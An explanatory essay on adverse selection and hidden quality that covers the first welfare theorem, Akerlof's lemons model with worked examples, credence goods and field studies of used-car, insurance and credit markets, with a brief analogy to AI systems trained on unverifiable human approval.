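# Hidden quality and market failure: adverse selection, the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem, and AI outputs that people cannot check

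## What competitive markets promise and what they assume about information

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a transaction knows something relevant to its value that the other side does not. The owner of a used car knows how often it has broken down, but a stranger looking it over does not. People who apply for life insurance often know more than the insurer about how long they are likely to live. In the 1970s, George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz showed how such gaps affect markets, work for which they shared the 2001 Nobel memorial prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the award, opens with puzzles their work helped solve, including why moneylenders in poor countries charge such high interest and why people looking for a good used car usually go to a dealer.

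The failures of these markets are easiest to see by comparison with the standard account of a market that works, which economists call the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, or the first welfare theorem.

### The first welfare theorem

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a trader who seeks only his own gain often serves the public, as if an invisible hand led him to an end that was "no part of his intention". Smith never put the idea in a form that anyone could prove. According to *Welfare Economics* (1987) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Abba Lerner, Oskar Lange and Kenneth Arrow did so between 1934 and 1951.

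The theorem connects competitive equilibrium to Pareto efficiency. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply meets demand for every good, while each person buys the best bundle they can afford and each firm earns the largest profit it can. Debreu (2013), in *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum*, a reissue of a 1954 paper, describes the same state as one in which no consumer can do better without spending more and no producer can make a larger profit. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no feasible change makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.

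By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Write xᵢ* for the bundle that person i holds in equilibrium and uᵢ for that person's utility, a number that is higher for bundles the person likes better. Then:

no feasible allocation x has uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ*) for every i, with > for at least one i.

The proof is short. Take an economy in which people only exchange what they already own, let ωᵢ be the bundle that person i starts with, and let p be the list of equilibrium prices, so that p · ωᵢ is that person's income. Suppose that an allocation x did make someone better off and nobody worse off. Whoever prefers their new bundle could have bought anything within their income, and bought xᵢ* instead, so the new bundle must have been too expensive. Those who like the new bundle exactly as well as the old must find that it costs at least their whole income. If it cost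 less, they could have spent the change on something slightly better. (This step relies on a mild assumption, local nonsatiation: near any bundle there is another that the person likes a little more.) Adding up over everyone gives

p · Σxᵢ > p · Σωᵢ.

The better allocation would cost more than everything in the economy is worth, so it is impossible, because a feasible allocation can include only what exists. Adding firms changes the argument little. Their profits are part of people's incomes, and each firm has already chosen its most profitable plan at these prices, so no other production plan would raise total income.

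The economist Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, calls this "the most important argument in all of neoclassical economic theory". Older proofs used calculus and assumed that everyone consumes some of every good. During a talk about housing, Arrow noticed that this assumption was wrong, since most people consume none of most goods and live in only one kind of house. The argument from cost applies to these people too.

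Pareto efficiency is a modest standard in that an economy where one person owns nearly everything can meet it. An entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics treats this neglect of distribution as the most fundamental objection to the standard. But the standard is also demanding. The same entry points out that if people set all consumption and production by throwing darts at a board, they would have zero chance of hitting an efficient outcome.

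Nobody in the proof aims at efficiency. Each person considers only prices and their own wants, without knowing anyone else's. Geanakoplos reports that Arrow considered unintended consequences the most important idea in the social sciences. Competitive markets have many of them. For example, firms seeking higher profits compete until they drive profits to zero. For this reason, people cite markets as a case of benign optimization, a process that optimizes its own measure, such as profit or approval, and thereby leaves the people it affects well off.

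The example also appears in the debate about artificial intelligence. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes 2024) invokes the theorem for the claim that equilibrium prices steer even "wildly mis-aligned" agents to an efficient result. It then shows that the claim fails in an economy run by machines once prices cannot fully distinguish one machine's software from another's. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* discusses Smith's butcher and baker and cautions that markets do not align self-interest with the common good by magic. The essay *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* starts from the odd fact that a mindless process seems to resist government interference. Under a price cap, for instance, queues form and quality declines.

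### The assumptions, and the step that fails

The theorem holds under four conditions. Buyers and sellers must be price-takers, each too small to move the price. Markets must be complete, so that everything people care about has a market and a price. There must be no externalities, meaning effects on other people that bypass the price system, such as factory smoke that dirties the laundry next door. And buyers must know the quality of what they buy. Textbooks often state this last condition only as "perfect information". *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), which restates the theorem for an economy with artificial agents, is more specific and requires that the relevant attributes of goods have their own prices or assignments.

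The assumption that quality is known is closely related to the assumption that markets are complete. Arrow broadened the definition of a commodity so that, in Geanakoplos's example, an apple in New York is a different good depending on how much snow is falling in Paris. A reliable used car and an unreliable one are different goods in the same sense, and if each had its own market and price, the theorem would cover both. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of this case, any price between what a car is worth to its seller and what it is worth to a buyer benefits them both, for either kind of car, and every worthwhile trade takes place. But if buyers cannot tell the two kinds apart, owners of unreliable cars will offer them as reliable ones, and the two markets will merge into one with a single price for both.

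Hidden quality can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to any buyer and a bad car $4,000, and equal numbers of each are on sale. A car picked at random is worth $7,000 on average, and competition among buyers sets the price there. The owner of one more good car values it at $8,000 and therefore keeps it. If a buyer who still has no car bought this one for $9,000, he and the owner would each be $1,000 better off, but in equilibrium the sale does not happen because he cannot tell that the car is good.

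In the proof, a bundle that someone prefers always costs more than that person's income, but here the buyer prefers one that costs less. He would give up $9,000 in cash for a car that the market prices at $7,000, so his new bundle is worth $2,000 less at market prices than his old one. The owner's new bundle is worth $2,000 more. The two changes cancel, so the better allocation costs exactly the economy's total income, and the contradiction that the proof uses to rule out a better allocation does not arise.

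When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, the price works like a tax on owners of good cars, who receive $3,000 less than their car is worth to a buyer, and a subsidy to owners of bad cars, who receive $3,000 more. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) makes the same comparison for wages, since an employer who cannot tell workers apart pays the less productive more than they produce and the more productive less. Owners of good cars can respond to the implicit tax by not selling, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and then the price. In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, this can continue until little or nothing is left to trade.

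### Efficient compared with what

A fair test of a market is whether a planner who faces the same limits on information as the traders could still improve the outcome. A planner who knew the condition of every car could solve the problem in the example by telling the buyer which one to take, but that comparison proves little because nobody in a position to intervene has that knowledge.

An equilibrium is constrained Pareto efficient if a planner who faces the same limits on information and markets as the traders cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's treatment of hidden quality, for example, the government may know what classes of people the economy contains, but not which class each person belongs to. It can tax or subsidize goods and pay everyone the same lump sum. In discussing insurance, they grant that everyone would gain if insurers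 could monitor their customers for free, but call this "an irrelevant comparison".

Harold Demsetz had made a related point in 1969, in an essay that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. He objected to comparing an imperfect institution with an ideal norm, which he called the "nirvana approach", and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another. The constrained benchmark only partly answers his objection, because it limits what the planner knows but still assumes the planner is competent and well-meaning. It is still a much easier test for a market to pass than full efficiency, but Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that markets with hidden quality generally fail it.

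### Hidden types and hidden actions

One side of a deal may not know what the other side is like, or what it does. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called these two problems hidden information and hidden action. The older names, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance and are still used, though Arrow thought they properly fitted only special cases.

Adverse selection begins with a hidden type, a fact about one party that the other cannot see and that is already settled when they meet. Some buyers of life insurance are more likely than others to die young, and at least some of them know it. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges everyone the same premium, those at high risk buy more cover and those at low risk buy less. The insurer therefore attracts a riskier mix of customers than the population as a whole. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes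 that, strictly speaking, "hidden information" describes the cause and "adverse selection" the consequence.

Moral hazard arises when one side takes an action that affects the other but that the other cannot observe. Arrow traces the term to fire insurance, which makes people less careful and makes arson profitable for a few of them. His other examples include a tenant farmer whose landlord cannot see how hard he works and a physician whose diligence the patient cannot check. In each case, luck also affects the result. Without luck, the landlord could work out the tenant's effort from the size of the harvest.

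The distinction matters for remedies, since hidden types call for a way to sort people or goods and hidden actions call for incentives. Real contracts often have to do both. A deductible, the part of a loss that an insurance customer pays, gives the customer a reason to be careful and also deters people who expect to make many claims. Someone who observes only that customers with small deductibles claim more often cannot tell whether those customers are less careful because of the small deductible or chose it because they expected to claim more. The used car is mainly a case of hidden type, as is most of what follows from it.

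### Goods that buyers can judge before purchase, after use or never

How long a buyer stays ignorant of quality depends on the good. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which people can judge by inspecting them before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, wine as an experience good and repair services as a credence good.

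Driving a car after a repair may not reveal whether the repair was necessary. If an engine needs a small adjustment and the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs well afterwards. The owner would notice an insufficient repair because the fault would still be there, but an excessive repair feels the same as the right one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows what to look for may be able to see whether it was broken.

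Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, as Dulleck and colleagues point out. It can mean a service such as a repair, where customers can see the result but do not know what the problem required. It can also mean a product such as dolphin-friendly tuna or organic food, where customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. In both cases, customer satisfaction is poor evidence of quality.

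Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This difference is consistent with surgeons operating too readily on patients who cannot judge the advice, but doctors' families may also be healthier than average or warier of surgery.

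How far a market can correct itself depends on which class a good falls into. A restaurant that serves bad wine loses its regulars, but a garage that replaces sound engines may keep its customers for years, because those who never discover the waste have no reason to leave or to warn others.

### How much damage, and whether anyone must intend it

This does not settle how much damage hidden quality does. In the invented example, the economy lost one trade worth $2,000. Real losses might stay that small, or they might spread until good cars disappear from the market. Sellers and buyers have ways to limit the losses, but these also cost something.

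It is also unclear whether the damage depends on anyone's intentions. The step that failed in the proof concerned only what the buyer could tell apart, and the arithmetic did not include what the sellers knew or wanted, although the familiar story involves an owner who knowingly passes off a bad car as good. If the damage does not require deception, similar trouble could arise wherever people select things by how they look but care about something they cannot see. This may happen when developers train an AI system on the approval of people who cannot check its answers.

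## How hidden quality shrinks a market

Whether good cars stay on the market depends on the share of bad ones. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' version, which has two grades of car, the good ones leave when their owners value them above what an average car is worth to a buyer. In the earlier example, half the cars were bad, and the price of $7,000 was too low for an owner who valued a good car at $8,000. If all owners of good cars valued them at $8,000, every good car would leave, and buyers who realized this would pay only the $4,000 that a bad car is worth to them. If only one car in four were bad, an average car would be worth $8,500 to a buyer, and all the cars would sell.

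The damage stops there when a market has only two grades. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that with many grades, each departure can set off the next, a chain economists call unraveling. In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, Akerlof (2003) recalls that he came to this problem by asking why sales of new cars fluctuate so much, which led him to ask why people buy new cars at all when they could buy used ones. One reason was that they distrusted the motives of anyone selling a used car.

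### A market that disappears

In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. Owners know the quality of their cars, while buyers know only the range of quality and the price. Nobody minds risk, and a second car is worth as much to a person as the first. Akerlof admitted that these last two assumptions were unrealistic, but they separate the effect of hidden quality from the effect of disliking risk.

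Every car in this economy is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The average car has quality 1, so selling all the cars to buyers who can afford them would create 0.5 units of value per car.

Now suppose that buyers cannot see quality and all cars sell at one price, p. An owner sells only if the car's quality is p or less. The cars on offer therefore run from 0 to p and have an average quality of p/2. To a buyer, such a car is worth on average

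1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p.

At any positive price, then, a buyer can expect a car worth only three quarters of what he pays. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars withdraw them and average quality falls in proportion, so no cars sell.

The market unravels in rounds. If buyers naively expect every car to be for sale, they expect an average quality of 1 and offer 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 refuse, so buyers lower their offer, more owners refuse, and the process repeats.

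| Price | Owners willing to sell | Average quality of their cars | What buyers would then pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.500 | 75% | 0.750 | 1.125 |
| 1.125 | 56% | 0.563 | 0.844 |
| 0.844 | 42% | 0.422 | 0.633 |
| 0.633 | 32% | 0.316 | 0.475 |

The price falls by a quarter each round. After ten cuts it is about 0.08, and only 4% of owners would still sell. The rounds need not happen in real time, because a buyer who thinks the whole chain through will refuse to buy at the start. The end point is an equilibrium in which nobody trades. *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (Hendren, 2014) distinguishes this from another result that economists also call unraveling, in which competing insurers keep undercutting each other's contracts and no equilibrium exists.

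The collapse depends on how much more buyers value the cars than owners do. If buyers value a car at k times its quality, the cars on offer at price p are worth kp/2 to them on average, which covers the price only if k is at least 2. If k is above 2, buyers would pay more than the going price, so their competition raises it and better cars come onto the market until all of them sell. If k is even slightly below 2, say 1.99, no car sells, although trade would almost double the value of each one.

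### A market that shrinks without vanishing

Two journals rejected Akerlof's paper as trivial, and referees for a third argued that he must be wrong, since otherwise no goods could be traded. Akerlof notes that this exaggerated his claim. Total collapse was one possible outcome, and a small change in the example's numbers gives a milder result.

Let quality run evenly from 1 to 2, and let buyers value a car at 1.2 times its quality. At a price p between 1 and 2, the cars on offer run from 1 to p and average (1 + p)/2. The price settles where it equals what those cars are worth to buyers:

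p = 1.2 × (1 + p)/2, so p = 1.5.

If buyers begin by expecting every car to be for sale, they offer 1.8, then 1.68, then about 1.61, with smaller and smaller cuts until the price settles at 1.5. At that price, the half of owners whose cars have quality up to 1.5 sell. These cars have an average quality of 1.25 and are worth 1.5 to buyers on average, so buyers break even overall, though individual results range from a loss of 0.3 on the worst car to a gain of 0.3 on the best one sold.

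Each sale creates 0.25 units of value on average. Only half the owners sell, so the gain is 0.125 per owner. If all the cars were sold, the gain would be 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 per owner. The market therefore achieves about 42% of the possible gain. The lost trades are the more valuable ones, because a 20% gain is worth more on a good car than on a bad one.

In the textbook chapter *Adverse Selection*, Rasmusen (2005) works through a similar market. Buyers again value cars 20% more than sellers do, but quality runs from 2,000 to 6,000. The price settles at $3,000, and only cars of quality 2,000 to 3,000 sell, a quarter of the total. By the same arithmetic as before, these sales produce about 16% of the possible gain. This share is lower than in the earlier market because the best car is now three times as good as the worst, instead of twice as good.

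In both markets the price is 1.5 times the quality of the worst car. More generally, if the worst car has quality a and buyers value cars at k times their quality, with k below 2, the price is

p = ka/(2 − k),

as long as this is less than the quality of the best car. If it is more, all the cars sell. The best cars do not appear in the formula, so adding still better ones to the population does nothing for the price and only increases the number that stay unsold.

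The formula also shows that the total collapse in Akerlof's example depends on the worst car being worthless. With a = 0, the price is zero. If the worst car had quality 0.5 instead, and buyers still valued cars at 1.5 times their quality, the price would be 1.5 and two thirds of the cars would sell. If the worst car had quality two thirds, all the cars would sell.

In insurance, the counterpart of the worthless car is a customer certain to suffer the loss. This customer gains nothing from a policy priced at its true cost, because the premium would equal the payout. Hendren shows that an insurance market disappears when nobody is willing to pay the average cost of covering people at least as risky as themselves. With two types of customer, this can happen only if the riskier type is certain to suffer the loss. If riskier customers might escape it, they will want insurance even at a price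 that reflects their own risk, so some insurance will still be sold.

### Why good quality does not pay

Akerlof traced the problem to buyers judging goods by the average of a group, which spreads the reward for one seller's better car across all the sellers. If 1,000 cars are on sale and one owner swaps in a car that is one unit better, the average rises by a thousandth of a unit. The owner gives up the whole unit and receives about a thousandth of its value through a higher price. The private return to quality is thus far below the social return, and Akerlof concluded that government intervention could in some cases make everyone better off.

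Hidden quality causes existing goods to be sorted badly, as in the car example, and it can also discourage people from creating quality in the first place. Akerlof's example was the hiring of minority workers in the United States. If employers cannot tell how well an applicant is trained and use race as a rough statistic instead, the student gets little of the reward for good schooling, because much of it goes to the group through its average. This harms people who are already disadvantaged, even if the employer is not prejudiced.

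Akerlof compared the departure of good cars to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If a worn coin buys as much as a full-weight one, people spend the worn coin and keep the other. Owners likewise keep good cars because they sell at the same price as bad ones. But he considered the analogy incomplete. People can presumably tell good coins from bad, and the two circulate together because the exchange rate between them is even. Good and bad cars sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. A government could therefore let good coins trade at a premium, but allowing separate prices for good and bad cars would not be enough to produce them.

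He also used the model to measure the cost of dishonesty, which consists of what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that disappears because some people pass off bad goods as good. In the market that collapses, the lost trade is the entire cost, because nobody buys and so nobody overpays. The economy loses half a unit of value for every car, but there are no cheated customers to complain. "Dishonesty" is a loose term here, since the owners in the model make no false statements and only accept or refuse a price.

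Anyone who can recognize a car's quality can profit by up to the difference between what it is worth to its owner and to a buyer. Akerlof thought that recognizing quality was a merchant's essential skill. He argued that poor countries need more of this skill because quality there varies more, and mentioned Indian housewives who had to pick out stones that someone had deliberately added to rice from the bazaar, matching the grains in color and shape. Capable people who spend time sorting goods have less time to produce them.

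Credit works in a similar way. In India in the 1960s, large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. Despite this gap, an outsider who borrowed in the city to lend in the village was likely to lose money. The moneylender knew which borrowers would repay, but the outsider did not and so was likely to attract the bad risks.

In insurance, the same process raises prices instead of lowering them. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers drop out, which raises the average cost of covering the rest. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. These figures fit his explanation but don't establish it. He noted that most medical insurance came through group policies, which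 generally required people to be healthy enough to work, so retirement could explain some of the drop. He thought his argument supported Medicare, the public program for older people, because any company that offered them insurance would attract too many sick people, even if everyone was willing to pay the expected cost of their own cover.

### What the model assumes

All the cars in the model sell at a single price. Rasmusen, following work by Charles Wilson, adds an eccentric buyer who would pay $100,000 for a car of quality 5,000 or more and nothing for any other. At the going price of $3,000, no car that good is for sale. If he offers $6,000, every owner is willing to sell, and a quarter of the cars meet his standard. The market then has two prices, and more owners want to sell at the higher price than he wants to buy from. A buyer can sensibly offer more in the hope of better quality,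 even though his demand then rises with the price.

Buyers and sellers also meet only once in the model. An owner of a good car might do better to wait until the bad ones have sold, but if buyers expected this, owners of bad cars would wait too. Janssen and Roy (2002), in *Dynamic Trading in a Durable Good Market with Asymmetric Information*, analyzed a competitive market that stays open over many periods. The worst cars sell first at low prices, price and average quality then rise, and cars of every quality sell within a finite time. The loss now comes from delay and is greatest for owners of the best cars.

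The model also assumes that buyers cannot inspect a car or get their money back if it turns out badly. Real buyers often hire a mechanic, and many sellers offer guarantees. The textbook chapter *Market for Lemons* points out that these remedies have costs, and that people's willingness to pay for them is a sign that the problem is real. Its example of a good that is hard to inspect is an idea that the inventor cannot patent. A computer company will not pay for the idea without knowing what it is, but once it knows, it can copy the idea for free.

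Finally, Akerlof assumes that buyers correctly anticipate the average quality of what sellers will offer them, which real people find hard. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman that uses Akerlof's numbers on a larger scale. Participants bid for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, who know the value, and 50% more to the bidder. The best bid is zero, for the same reason that no car sells. Over 90% of participants bid more than zero, and most bid between $50 and $75. They typically reasoned that the company was worth $50 on average, and therefore $75 to them, without asking what it would be worth if the owners accepted. In a later study, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

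Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the seller to test whether people were misjudging what others would do. Participants bid on face-down cards with values from 0 to 99. If a bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant received one and a half times that value, minus the bid. Participants still bid between 29 and 39 on average, depending on the version. When the researchers presented a simplified form of the task as a choice between lotteries with stated odds, about 80% chose correctly. People seem to have trouble working out what a successful bid would imply about value.

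Such mistakes allow trade to continue at the buyer's expense. A buyer who bids $60 for the company succeeds 60% of the time. When he does, the shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to him. He loses $15 on average and the owners gain $30, so the deal creates value even though he would have done better not to bid.

Whether a whole market behaves this way depends on its design. In *Iterative Reasoning in an Experimental "Lemons" Market*, Kirstein and Kirstein tested one market that in theory should have collapsed completely and another that should have collapsed in part. Even after 20 repetitions, the results were closer to efficiency than the theory predicts. Perfect rationality requires infinitely many steps of reasoning, as they noted in an earlier version of the paper, but they expected real players to take only a few. However, *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental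 Markets* (2022) revisited classic experiments from 1986 and 1991, using goods of two qualities, and found strong support for the original hypotheses. Giving sellers fixed identities, so that buyers could recognize them in later rounds, was not enough to make the market efficient.

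## What studies of real markets found

Field studies have found adverse selection in some markets but not in others, and sometimes in only one part of a market. In an experiment, the researcher sets the quality of every good and can count the trades that fail to happen. Sales records from real markets do not show hidden quality, so field studies look for indirect evidence, such as repairs after a sale, price differences between sellers with different motives, or insurance claims that the insurer did not foresee.

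### Used vehicles

Eric Bond published an early direct test of adverse selection in 1982. If owners keep good trucks and sell bad ones, trucks bought used should break down more often than trucks still with their first owner. Bond compared the two groups in a 1977 US Census survey of over 13,000 pickups. *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules* (Hoffer and Pratt, 1987) describes the data. After adjusting for age and mileage, Bond found no significant difference in major engine repairs. He concluded that reputation and other market forces had prevented the problem.

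A dispute followed, which Lacko (1986) recounts in *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, a staff report to the US Federal Trade Commission. Pratt and Hoffer used the survey again in 1984 to compare trucks bought used in the past year with all the others, and found that the recent purchases needed more repairs. But they had not adjusted for age or mileage. Bond replied that the difference disappeared among trucks less than ten years old, but that older trucks did cost more to repair if they had been traded recently. Hoffer and Pratt later cited this reply as finding no lemons market, omitting its result for older trucks.

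Lacko saw two possible explanations for Bond's result for newer trucks. Reputation might have solved the problem, or sellers might have known no more than buyers. To separate the two, he compared cars bought from friends and relatives with cars bought from strangers through newspaper ads. A stranger who sells one car has no reputation to protect, so if owners know more than buyers, the cars in the ads should be worse. Among cars up to seven years old, he found no sign that sellers knew more, and they seemed as uncertain about quality as buyers. Among cars eight to fifteen years old, the evidence suggested that many owners of good cars did not sell through the ads. Dealers in older cars seemed to overcome this problem at least partly.

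Another approach is to compare sellers who have different reasons for selling. Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, studied an auction where dealers sell cars to one another. Each car is up for sale for about a minute and a half, and bidders may look under the hood but not drive it. Some sellers are new-car dealers. They take old cars in part exchange, but their customers mostly want recent models, so they have to get rid of many good old cars. Dealers who sell only used cars can retail the good ones themselves and send the rest to auction. If bidders understand this, they should pay new-car dealers more for cars that look the same.

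Genesove surveyed dealers in the region and recorded the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989. For 1984 models, new-car dealers sold 55% of their trade-ins wholesale and used-car dealers sold 28%. Bidders paid new-car dealers 17% more than used-car dealers for these cars, or about $400. For 1987 and 1988 models, the two kinds of dealer sold similar shares and received similar prices, as the theory predicts. But for 1985 models he found no significant premium, although new-car dealers sold 43% wholesale and used-car dealers 27%. A joint test of the two model years in which he expected a premium gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in nine, and he called the evidence weak.

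Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz applied the same idea to workers who had lost their jobs, in a 1991 study described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. An employer who chooses whom to lay off tends to choose the less able, but when a plant closes, everyone loses their job. Workers from closed plants found new jobs more easily, and at higher wages, than laid-off workers who looked the same on paper.

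Car inspections measure quality more directly. The Swiss canton of Basle-City requires owners to have their cars inspected every three years, and in some cases also when they sell. Emons and Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, examined 5,333 inspections of cars from 1985. Inspectors found a defect in 25% of cars in for the routine check, 47% of cars being sold privately and 17% of cars being sold by dealers. Higher mileage did not explain the poor condition of the privately sold cars. The dealers had probably repaired theirs before the inspection. Only 165 of the inspections were for private sales, against 1,626 for dealer sales, and Emons and Sheldon concluded that the lemons problem existed but was not widespread.

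Some people knowingly buy a car in poor condition because it is cheap and they can fix it or put up with it, so worse cars on the market do not by themselves prove that buyers are unaware of the cars' quality. Emons and Sheldon therefore also looked at how long buyers kept their cars. If buyers discover faults after the purchase and resell the car, resale should be most likely early in ownership and then become rarer. The registration records fit that pattern.

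Peterson and Schneider (2014), in *Adverse selection in the used-car market*, separated informed bargain hunters from uninformed buyers by treating a car as a collection of parts. A buyer can see a dented door but not a worn transmission. Using repair and turnover patterns in a US household survey, they found adverse selection linked to the engine and transmission. For the body, they found that cars in different condition went to different kinds of buyer, as expected when damage is visible. Air-conditioning behaved like a visible part in warm months and like a hidden one in cold months, when a buyer is unlikely to test it. Because the season changes what a buyer can easily check but not the machinery, this is some of the most convincing evidence that the information gap itself matters.

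In the most recent large study, *Durables and lemons*, Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated that gap in money. They linked Danish records of car ownership from 1992 to 2009 to the owners' income and wealth, and fitted a model in which households sell to dealers who cannot see a car's quality. They define the lemons penalty as the difference between what the average car of a given kind is worth and what dealers pay for one.

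| Years owned | Average value, % of new price | Dealer's price, % of new price | Lemons penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 69 | 12 |
| 2 | 67 | 61 | 6 |
| 3 | 57 | 54 | 3 |
| 4 | 49 | 47 | 2 |

The penalty discourages early sales. In the model, owners have sold only 5% of cars after one year, but would have sold 81% if dealers could see quality. The 81% figure is for an extreme case in which selling costs nothing else. Because nobody can observe the penalty directly, Blundell and colleagues infer it mainly from how long people keep their cars. They also assume that dealers learn nothing from inspecting cars, which probably overstates the gap. They tested the model on behavior they had not used to fit it. When Danes lost their jobs, they traded down to cheaper cars about as often as the model with hidden quality predicts, and much less often than in a version where everyone sees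 quality and sellers pay an ordinary transaction cost.

The penalty is largest for nearly new cars, whereas Lacko and Bond found trouble only in old ones. But the studies cover different transactions. Lacko looked at what private buyers got, and the Danish model concerns what dealers pay households. It is also unusual for an owner to sell a nearly new car, so a dealer may reasonably wonder why.

### Insurance and credit

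Insurers eventually learn something about the quality of the risks they took on, because customers make claims. In the standard test, called the positive correlation test, researchers check whether people with more cover claim more. They must compare customers whom the insurer treats alike. If young drivers have more accidents but the insurer already charges them for it, their age is not hidden information. Once researchers have adjusted for everything that goes into the price, any remaining link between cover and claims points to something the insurer could not see.

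As with small deductibles, a positive correlation could come from adverse selection, moral hazard or both. Its absence is therefore evidence against both, unless something else offsets their effects.

Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié applied the test to French car insurance in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000). French law requires drivers to insure against harm to others, and they can pay more for comprehensive cover. Among young drivers with similar characteristics, those who bought comprehensive cover had no more accidents than those who bought the minimum. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that earlier studies of car insurance had given some support to adverse selection. The French result showed that economists could not simply assume it was present.

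New drivers may not know whether they are good drivers. Alma Cohen's *Asymmetric Information and Learning* (2005), on an Israeli insurer, supports this explanation. She too found no link between cover and accidents among customers with less than three years' driving experience, but more experienced drivers who chose more cover had more accidents. An information gap takes time to develop because one side has to learn something that the other does not. Lacko's sellers of newer cars, like the new drivers, may not yet have learned how good their cars were.

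Annuities are insurance against living a long time. The customer pays a lump sum and receives an income for life, so healthy customers cost the insurer more. Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba, in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004), followed about 42,000 annuities sold by one large British insurer. Some annuities begin with low payments that rise each year, which suits people who expect to live long. Others guarantee payments for a number of years even if the customer dies, which suits people who expect to die soon. Buyers of the first kind lived longer than otherwise similar customers, and buyers of the second kind died earlier. Moral hazard is a poor explanation, because few people would change how long they live because of when their annuity pays out. Customers selected mainly through these features. The link between the size of an annuity and the buyer's lifespan was much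 weaker, so a study that measured only the amount of cover could have missed the selection.

Buyers can also have private information when coverage and risk are uncorrelated. Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found this in the American market for long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes, in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006). In a 1995 survey, older people estimated how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years. Their answers predicted who did, even after Finkelstein and McGarry adjusted for what insurers would know about them. People who gave higher estimates were also more likely to be insured. Contrary to the usual reasoning, the insured did not use nursing homes more than the uninsured.

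The explanation was a second hidden trait, caution. Cautious people, identified by habits such as wearing seat belts and getting preventive health care, were more likely to buy the insurance and less likely to need it. This effect, which economists call advantageous selection, roughly canceled the adverse selection in the averages, but it does not make the market efficient. At any price, some people buy because they expect to need care and others because they dislike risk, and the insurer still cannot set a price for each group. The offset is also specific to this market. In a 2009 review, Cohen and Peter Siegelman concluded that researchers should expect the link between cover and risk to vary across markets and even within one (quoted in Julius, 2014, *The evolution of the adverse selection problem*).

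In lending, a field experiment can separate the two explanations for a positive correlation, selection and moral hazard. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, in *Observing Unobservables* (2009), worked with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to former clients at randomly chosen interest rates. Some clients who accepted a high rate then learned that they would pay a lower one. If they repaid differently from borrowers who had been offered that lower rate from the start, the difference was due to selection. Comparing them with borrowers who had accepted the same high rate and did pay it showed the effect of the contract itself. Karlan and Zinman found stronger evidence of moral hazard than of selection. The lender already knew more about its former clients than a new lender would, which may have left less room for selection.

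### Markets that collapsed or never opened

In a well-documented case of adverse selection, Harvard University's more generous employee health plan collapsed. Until 1995 Harvard paid most of the plan's extra cost. It then began to contribute a fixed amount whichever plan an employee chose, so that the plans would have to compete on price. David Cutler and Sarah Reber described the result in *Paying for Health Insurance* (1998). The generous plan became much more expensive for employees, and those who left it were younger than those who stayed. This increased the plan's cost per member, which raised its premium and led more people to leave. Harvard dropped the plan within three years.

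The departures followed the chain in Akerlof's model. They began with a change in who paid, because Harvard's subsidy had kept healthy people in the plan before 1995. Cutler and Reber put the loss from adverse selection at 2 to 4% of baseline health spending. They also estimated that competition had lowered premiums by 5 to 8%, though part of such a saving comes out of insurers' profits and is not a gain to society as a whole.

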